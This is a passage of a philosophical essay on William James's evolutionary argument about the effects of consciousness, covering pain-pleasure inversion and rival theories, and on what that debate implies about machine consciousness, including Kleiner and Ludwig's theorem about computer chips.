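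Klein's evidence therefore counts heavily against the idea that each pain became attached to its injury separately by chance, but much less against an epiphenomenalist who assumes one general law. Suppose an animal can suffer ten kinds of injury. If each is separately as likely to feel good as bad, the chance that all ten feel bad is 1 in 1,024. If a single law determines how all ten feel, the chance is 1 in 2. The coincidence is then far smaller, though the epiphenomenalist still has to explain why the law makes the brain states caused by injury unpleasant rather than pleasant.

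A recent extension of the argument meets the same difficulty. In *The social origins of consciousness*, Andrews and Miller (2025) draw on Klein's reading of James and call the fact that worse pains go with worse harms "deep adaptive alignment". They apply it to the pain of isolation, and propose that feelings originally helped early animals stay with their groups once behaviour had become flexible and hard to predict. Their evidence includes an experiment in which trout, but not goldfish, tolerated increasingly strong shocks to approach a companion. Such experiments measure how much an animal will endure for company, but they cannot show whether the trout's feelings moved it or only the accompanying brain states did.

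### Reversing the feelings and the laws together

Joseph Corabi defended James's argument against William Robinson in 2008, but in *The Misuse and Failure of the Evolutionary Argument* (2014) he tried to refute it. Robinson replied on James's behalf, although he also rejects the argument. They agree on one important objection, that even if feelings have effects, natural selection may not explain why pleasure goes with benefit and pain with harm.

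Interactionists believe that laws of nature connect feelings with behaviour. If they are right, and these laws could have been different, we can imagine reversing an animal's feelings, the laws, or both. Each of the four creatures in this table has just touched a fire.

| Creature | Feeling | Law in its world | Behaviour | Does it survive? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Pain | Pain causes avoidance | Pulls away | Yes |
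| Feeling reversed | Pleasure | Pleasure causes pursuit | Stays in the fire | No |
| Law reversed | Pain | Pain causes pursuit | Stays in the fire | No |
| Both reversed | Pleasure | Pleasure causes avoidance | Pulls away | Yes |

When James imagined an animal that enjoys suffocation, he reversed the feeling but kept the law that animals seek what is pleasant and avoid what is painful. *Inferring Affective Consciousness in an Artificial Agent* (2026) restates his point on the same assumption, arguing that swapping one person's red for another's green would have no causal consequences, but swapping pleasure for pain would lead to choices that rule out long-term survival. That is true of a creature with only its feelings reversed. If the law is reversed too, the creature enjoys being burned but still pulls away, so it lives as long as an ordinary animal and leaves as many offspring.

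If pain causes avoidance, natural selection produces animals that suffer when burned, but if pleasure causes avoidance, it produces animals that enjoy burns and suffer when they eat. Natural selection could never favor one kind over the other, because a law of nature holds for every animal in a world, so the two kinds would never compete. An interactionist can therefore explain why pleasure goes with benefit and pain with harm only by assuming that pain causes avoidance. Robinson accepts this point. It puts interactionism and epiphenomenalism in nearly the same position, since each needs a general law that could have been reversed.

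In the Scientific American article *Why the Mystery of Consciousness Is Deeper Than We Thought*, the philosopher Philip Goff calls creatures like the last one "pain-pleasure inverts". He says many people expect evolution to explain why we are not like them, but he argues that evolutionary explanations of feeling already assume that we aren't. Philosophers now discuss this as part of a wider puzzle, "psychophysical harmony", about why conscious experience and behaviour fit together sensibly.

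Robinson disputes Corabi's other main criticism, that James mishandled the evidence. Corabi wanted to state the evidence as exactly as possible, by specifying which type of cut leads to which sensation and which movement. Robinson replies that such statements leave out what needs explaining, because they do not describe the cut as harmful or the sensation as unpleasant. He is right, since natural selection might explain why poisons generally taste bad, but nobody should expect it to predict the exact taste of each one.

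### Whether physicalism does better

Robinson thinks that physicalism fares no better, even though it needs no law to connect pain with the brain state that causes avoidance, because on this view pain *is* that brain state. Suppose neuroscientists discover that pleasure is the type of brain event that drives pursuit, and pain the type that drives avoidance. Nobody could have worked this out by thought alone. As far as anyone could tell beforehand, the event that drives pursuit might have turned out to be pain, and animals would then have thrived by approaching what hurt them. Physicalists say that a true identity could not have been otherwise, but that does not explain why pain is identical with one event and not the other.

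They can reply that identities need no explanation. Once we know that Mark Twain was Samuel Clemens, it makes no sense to ask why he was. Mørch reports Robinson's answer, from a 2007 article, that the identity of a feeling with a brain event stays puzzling in a way that ordinary identities do not.

Some physicalists go further and argue that "pain" simply means the state that makes an animal avoid things. If so, a creature attracted to pain is a contradiction in terms, and the match needs no explaining. Mørch objects that people can also think of pain in terms of how it feels, without reference to its effects. The table is therefore a problem only for those who find its reversed creatures conceivable, as James and Huxley both would have.

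Robinson calls James's argument "formidable" but is not persuaded by it. He thinks epiphenomenalists must either explain why pleasure goes with benefit and pain with harm or show that their rivals cannot explain it, and he does the latter. As Mørch paraphrases the criticism, epiphenomenalists must assume laws by which the brain states that cause avoidance also produce pain. These laws look arbitrary, but interactionists need equally specific laws about what pain does, and physicalists need equally specific identities between feelings and physical states. If this is correct, the match between feeling and benefit is no reason to prefer any of these theories, including epiphenomenalism.

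Other writers think James can keep part of his conclusion. Klein cites a 2015 article by John Wright as a limited defence of the argument. Besedin considers James's version unsound, because nobody can show by observation that consciousness matters to natural selection, but he proposes a more modest argument. He argues that epiphenomenalists give up the evolutionary importance of consciousness to protect causal closure, the principle that physical events have sufficient physical causes, and that a theory that kept both would be preferable. That is a reasonable goal, but such a theory would also have to explain why pain repels.

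### Pain that repels by its nature

Mørch proposes that pain makes a subject try to avoid it just because of how it feels, and that pleasure attracts for the same reason. On this "phenomenal powers view", no outside law connects the feeling with the effort, so the table's two creatures with reversed laws are impossible. That leaves the ordinary animal and the one that enjoys the fire. Natural selection can favor the first over the second, so James's explanation works after all.

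Mørch supports the view with an imaginary woman, Maya, who has never been able to feel pain and does not know that people avoid it. After a doctor cures her, she steps on a nail. Mørch thinks Maya would know from this single experience that the feeling will always make her try to avoid it unless she has some other motive. She would not need repeated trials to learn this, as people do to learn what magnets do.

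Readers of this story have long associated pain with injury, and may be crediting Maya with what they have learned themselves. Mørch answers that even strong expectations do not usually make the alternative inconceivable. People expect objects to push each other only by contact, yet they can imagine one object moving another from a distance. In a later draft, *Phenomenal Powers*, Mørch concedes that pain with no effects at all may seem conceivable at first. But she finds it inconceivable that pain could, by its very feel, produce any effect other than avoidance.

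People with pain asymbolia, a rare condition, report pains that do not bother them and that they do not try to avoid. Following the philosopher Nikola Grahek, Mørch says that ordinary pain has a sensory part and an unpleasant part, and that these patients feel only the sensory part. She says that masochists seek a pleasure that accompanies the pain. Both answers are plausible, but they make the view hard to test. If someone claimed to like an ache for its own sake, Mørch could always say that the ache lacked the unpleasant part or brought some pleasure with it.

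Accepting the view also creates problems in metaphysics. Physics describes how things behave, but never identifies a quality from which we could predict that behaviour without observing it. If the feel of pain is such a quality, then physical science leaves something out, and physicalism in its usual form is probably false. Interactionists face a different problem. If the brain's physical causes are already enough to move the hand, pain must either intervene in the chain of physical causes or cause a movement that would have happened anyway.

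To escape this problem, Mørch favours combining her view with Russellian monism, which holds that physics describes only what matter does, while consciousness, or something closely related to it, is what matter is like in itself. Her later draft says that all causal powers are of this kind. Explaining why burns hurt would then commit us to something like feeling in the basic constituents of the world, which is a lot to accept on the basis of what we can and cannot imagine about pain.

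The other proposed explanations of the match require assumptions at least as large. Some philosophers attribute it to God. Goff considers this an overreaction and suggests laws of nature that work from the future to the present, towards goals such as harmony between consciousness and behaviour. Some physicists appeal to many universes to explain why the constants of nature permit life, but this approach does not work here. Observers could not exist in a universe without life, but as Mørch notes, they could easily exist in one where food hurts and they eat it anyway.

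In *Fundamental Physics, Existential Risks and Human Futures* (2026), the physicist Adrian Kent accepts James's argument but says he still struggles even to sketch a theory that would satisfactorily explain the match. He thinks the argument points to new dynamical laws associated with consciousness, whereas epiphenomenalism suggests there are none. He also mentions a proposal to test for such laws by looking for deviations from quantum theory on a quantum computer.

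## What the dispute implies about conscious machines

The word "automaton" conflates the question of whether a machine can be conscious with the question of whether consciousness has any effects. Huxley regarded living bodies as machines and thought many of them were conscious, but he denied that their consciousness had any effects. James thought consciousness did have effects, but "Are We Automata?" concerns brains and does not discuss whether anyone could build a mind. The two questions are independent, so someone could believe that a computer might feel pain but that the pain would have no effect, or that pain moves people's hands but no computer could feel it.

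### Bonnet's automaton

In *On the Hypothesis that Animals Are Automata, and Its History*, Huxley quoted the eighteenth-century Genevan naturalist Charles Bonnet, who supposed that God could make an automaton that exactly imitated everything a man does, including the internal motions that give rise to ideas. Objects would act on its senses, its senses on its brain, and its brain on its muscles, so that it approached things that would preserve it and avoided things that would destroy it. Its words would be motions in the organs of hearing and voice, and the order of these motions would represent reasoning. Two automata built on the same model would behave differently if they had met with different things. Bonnet said that the automaton would become a man if it were given a soul that watched its movements and believed itself to be their author.

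On the automaton theory, consciousness has no effect on behaviour, so a machine would answer every question the same way with or without it. The machine's behaviour could therefore be evidence of consciousness only indirectly, as a sign that the machine has the kind of inner workings that produce consciousness.

Huxley also compared consciousness to the sound of a clock's bell. A clock without a bell keeps the same time, so someone who could not hear it strike would have to open the case to find out whether it had one. Huxley judged animals in roughly this way. He believed the nervous system contains "special apparatus" for producing sensations, emotions and ideas, and since other vertebrates have the relevant part of the brain, he inferred that they feel. A computer has no such part, so Huxley's reasoning gives no grounds for thinking it conscious. But the reasoning does not prove that a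 computer lacks consciousness, since nobody knows which feature of the brain produces it.

Feelings that have no effect on behavior could still matter morally. Huxley wrote that he would be glad if Descartes had been right that animals feel nothing, given how much pain the struggle for existence must involve. But wrongly denying that animals feel could have terrible consequences for domestic animals, so he thought it safer to assume that they do. The same caution could apply to a machine, whether or not any feelings it had influenced what it did.

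### Magnets, scales and chess programs

James used machines mainly as a contrast to minds. He wrote that a locomotive would run off an open drawbridge "as cheerfully" as it would go anywhere else. It would have to compare two destinations to prefer one, and James thought comparison required consciousness. He held that two things must "meet on equal terms" to be compared, and he called consciousness the place where they meet. Both things "equally appeal" to consciousness in a real comparison, whereas only the iron filings affect James's magnet.

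This rule excludes magnets, but it does not obviously exclude a pair of scales. Both weights act on the scales, which tip towards the heavier. A chess program does something more elaborate, scoring thousands of possible moves, including those it rejects, before playing the best. James could answer that neither the scales nor the program is aware of what it compares. That may be true, but then by "comparison" he means conscious comparison, and we cannot infer that a machine is conscious merely because it weighs alternatives.

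James did not rule out conscious machines. He allowed that a physical process may be given a mind, and even imagined an atom with a dreamlike sense of what else it might be doing. He insisted only that anyone who ascribes a mind to a physical process is no longer describing purely physical relations.

### The automatic sweetheart

James came closer to the idea of an artificial person in a footnote to *The Meaning of Truth* (1909), although his subject there was God. He had argued in a lecture that "God" and "matter" could count as synonyms as long as they had the same future consequences. He soon saw a flaw in this, and explained it by imagining an "automatic sweetheart", a soulless body that laughs, talks, blushes and nurses her lover exactly as a living woman would. James said that nobody would regard her as a full equivalent of a living woman, because people crave sympathy and love, and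 value kind treatment mainly as a sign of the consciousness they believe lies behind it. He thought a universe without God would disappoint them in the same way, even if matter did everything that God does.

In the footnote, James explains why people care whether a companion is conscious, but he offers no way to find out. He added that nobody takes the automatic sweetheart seriously as a hypothesis. That is no longer true, since people now argue about whether chatbots that express affection feel any.

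James could reconcile the example with the 1879 article's claim that consciousness steers the brain, which seems to imply that a body without consciousness would not behave so well. He could say that a woman's brain would become erratic if it lost consciousness, but that a body with different machinery might produce the same conduct by other means.

The American philosopher Edgar A. Singer, a former assistant of James's, denied that the automatic sweetheart could behave in every way as if she had a mind and yet lack one. He wrote in 1911 that consciousness "is not something inferred from behavior, it is behavior", as Dennen (2022) reports in *Mind as an Experimental Object*. On Singer's view, believing that someone has a mind means expecting certain behaviour from her, and further observation will confirm or refute the belief. If the sweetheart would pass every further test, she has a mind.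 Singer also thought that a question of fact has no meaning unless some experiment could help to answer it. Dennen notes that this would make at least some claims of both epiphenomenalists and interactionists meaningless.

The psychologist M. F. Washburn asked Singer what he would do with someone who sits thinking and does nothing else. He replied that he would first look for movements too slight to notice, mainly in the tongue and eyes, or for strain in the muscles that hold such movements back. This was a reasonable proposal in 1912, but people completely paralysed by a drug can remain awake and describe the experience afterwards. Singer could look for the thought in the brain instead. But if what happens inside the head counts, then a sweetheart that behaves just as it should might still lack a mind because of how it works inside.

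### A theorem about computer chips

Kleiner and Ludwig (2024), in *The case for neurons*, connect the two questions that the word "automaton" conflates. They prove that if consciousness is "dynamically relevant", AI systems running on present-day chips are not conscious. They do not cite James or Huxley, but they remark, much as James might have, that consciousness should affect how a system behaves if it is to have any evolutionary advantage.

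They explain dynamical relevance with a theory that predicts how a car moves when the driver steers and brakes. A heavy box in the boot changes the car's path, so the load is dynamically relevant. The colour of the seats changes nothing, so it is not. To apply the idea to consciousness, they compare what a system actually does with what a scientific theory that leaves consciousness out predicts it will do. If A is the actual course of the system's states and P is the predicted course, dynamical relevance means:

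*If the system is conscious, then A ≠ P.*

The second ingredient is how engineers make chips. Before manufacture, they use simulations and formal checks to make sure the design will carry out its specified instructions whatever the electrons do. For instance, electrons can tunnel through a thin insulating layer in a transistor, and designers have to stop this leakage from changing the results. After manufacture, engineers test the chip itself. If a chip is specified to return 4 for 2 + 2, any influence that would change the answer to 5 is a fault to prevent or correct.

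The simplest version of the proof has three steps:

1. If consciousness is dynamically relevant to computation, a conscious AI system departs from the computation that its specification predicts.
2. Engineers design and test chips so that they do not depart from it.
3. So an AI system running on these chips is not conscious.

Consciousness might instead alter how electrons move without changing any result, in which case the chip would pass every test. To deal with this possibility, Kleiner and Ludwig add the premise that whether an AI system is conscious depends only on its computation. If a system were conscious and its electrons departed slightly from what physics predicts, then a second system running the same computation, with electrons that do exactly what physics predicts, would be conscious too. But if consciousness is dynamically relevant, no conscious system does exactly what physics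 predicts. This is a contradiction, so the first system cannot have been conscious.

They call the added premise very weak, because people who ask whether an AI system is conscious are usually asking about its architecture and training. But someone who thinks consciousness depends on the chip's electrical activity can reject the premise, and without it the proof doesn't rule out a consciousness whose effects are too small to change a result.

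Kleiner and Ludwig answer several other objections. Testing misses some errors, but these are probably random, whereas Kleiner and Ludwig expect consciousness to have systematic effects. They also consider chips that give random outputs with probabilities fixed and guaranteed by the manufacturer. Consciousness might pick a particular output, but it could not change how often each one occurs or, in James's terms, load the dice. Quantum computers might leave more room for consciousness to have effects if it plays some part in measurement.

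An anonymous reviewer brought up theories on which particular physical states, such as those of living tissue, bring consciousness with them. If these theories make consciousness dynamically relevant, the theorem might seem to show that brains are unconscious too. Kleiner and Ludwig reply that the theorem applies only to systems that someone has designed and tested to follow a specification, and nobody has done this to a brain.

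### If consciousness is a computation

The view that consciousness is itself a kind of computation is a harder test for the theorem. According to global workspace theory, for example, a brain is conscious when a network of long-range connections shares information among many of its parts. If a programmer wrote such a workspace into a computer, the workspace would change what the computer does, so consciousness would have effects in the ordinary sense. Yet the chip would still follow its specification at every step, because the workspace is part of the program.

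Kleiner and Ludwig think global workspace theory makes consciousness dynamically relevant. They also prove that if consciousness is relevant at any level of description, it is relevant at the most basic level, which for practical purposes is quantum theory. A conscious system would therefore have to depart from what quantum theory predicts. Defenders of the workspace theory need not accept this, because a thermostat changes the temperature of a room without breaking any law of physics, and a workspace could change behaviour in the same way.

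Kleiner and Ludwig's main argument for dynamical relevance faces the same difficulty. In their example, a person presses a button when she consciously sees a picture. If the button press could not depend on whether she saw the picture, the experiment could not support any theory of consciousness. That is a good reason to think that the seeing influences the press, but a physicalist can say that the seeing is a brain process that causes the press just as physics predicts. Kleiner and Ludwig present dynamical relevance as the assumption that most needs further research, and do not claim to have established it.

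The theorem therefore matters most to interactionists like the James of 1879. He believed that feelings change which way the brain discharges. If he was right, a brain does not do quite what physics alone predicts, whereas engineers make sure that a chip computes exactly what its specification predicts. Epiphenomenalists can ignore the theorem because they think consciousness makes no difference, and physicalists can because they think the difference is physical. Interactionism is thus the hardest of the three views to reconcile with a conscious computer.

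Kleiner and Ludwig also conclude that if an AI system says it is conscious, consciousness cannot be the cause of that statement. If it were, consciousness would be dynamically relevant, and by the theorem the system would not be conscious. A physicalist can resist this conclusion too, but an epiphenomenalist should accept it and say the same about people.

### From a use in animals to feelings in machines

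Even if James had proved that consciousness helps animals steer themselves, it would not follow that a machine that steers equally well is conscious. The machine might steer by other means, just as aeroplanes fly without the feathers that help birds fly. An engineer can fit a locomotive with a device that stops it before an open drawbridge, and nobody supposes that the device feels fear.

The inference is especially weak on James's own account, because he thought consciousness corrected a particular fault, the instability of a flexible brain. A computer's switches are highly reliable, yet its programs can respond to an enormous variety of inputs, so the dilemma he described largely doesn't apply to it. When a computer makes mistakes, unstable circuits are seldom the cause.

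Two machines can also do the same task in very different ways. Some artificial neural networks contain loops that return signals to parts they have already passed. For a task of limited length, a programmer can replace such a network with a larger one that gives the same outputs but sends signals only forwards. According to integrated information theory, which ties consciousness to the way the parts of a system affect one another, the first network might be conscious to some degree and the second not at all. Critics treat this as an objection to the theory, since no test of behaviour could tell the two apart. But anyone who thinks consciousness depends on inner structure must accept that two machines could behave identically and still differ in consciousness.

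The neuroscientist Anil Seth argued in 2025 that we should not expect machines to become conscious just because they become more intelligent. Intelligence is what a system can do, which is different from consciousness, or what it experiences. The two go together in human beings, which may lead people to expect them together in machines. Seth also suspects that consciousness depends on being alive, and Kleiner and Ludwig quote his suggestion that it is "a property of only, but not all, living systems". The distinction between intelligence and consciousness is sound, and it shows that an intelligent machine might feel nothing. But it does not support the claim that only living systems are conscious, because it leaves open whether some machines could feel.

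The philosopher David Chalmers, who thinks conscious AI is possible, uses a thought experiment to argue against tying consciousness to living tissue. Surgeons replace a woman's nerve cells one by one with chips that respond to every signal exactly as the cells did. She goes on talking and acting as before. If silicon cannot support consciousness, her experience must fade or vanish along the way while she sincerely insists that nothing has changed. Chalmers finds it hard to believe that a rational person could be so wrong about her own experience, and concludes that she would still be conscious with a brain made entirely of chips.

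James would have had reason to question the start of this story. If consciousness influences nerve cells, then chips designed from the physics of those cells alone would not respond exactly as the cells did, and the woman's behaviour should change as the surgeons went on. If her behaviour stayed the same, that would be strong evidence against the view James defended in 1879, though it would not show whether she still felt anything.
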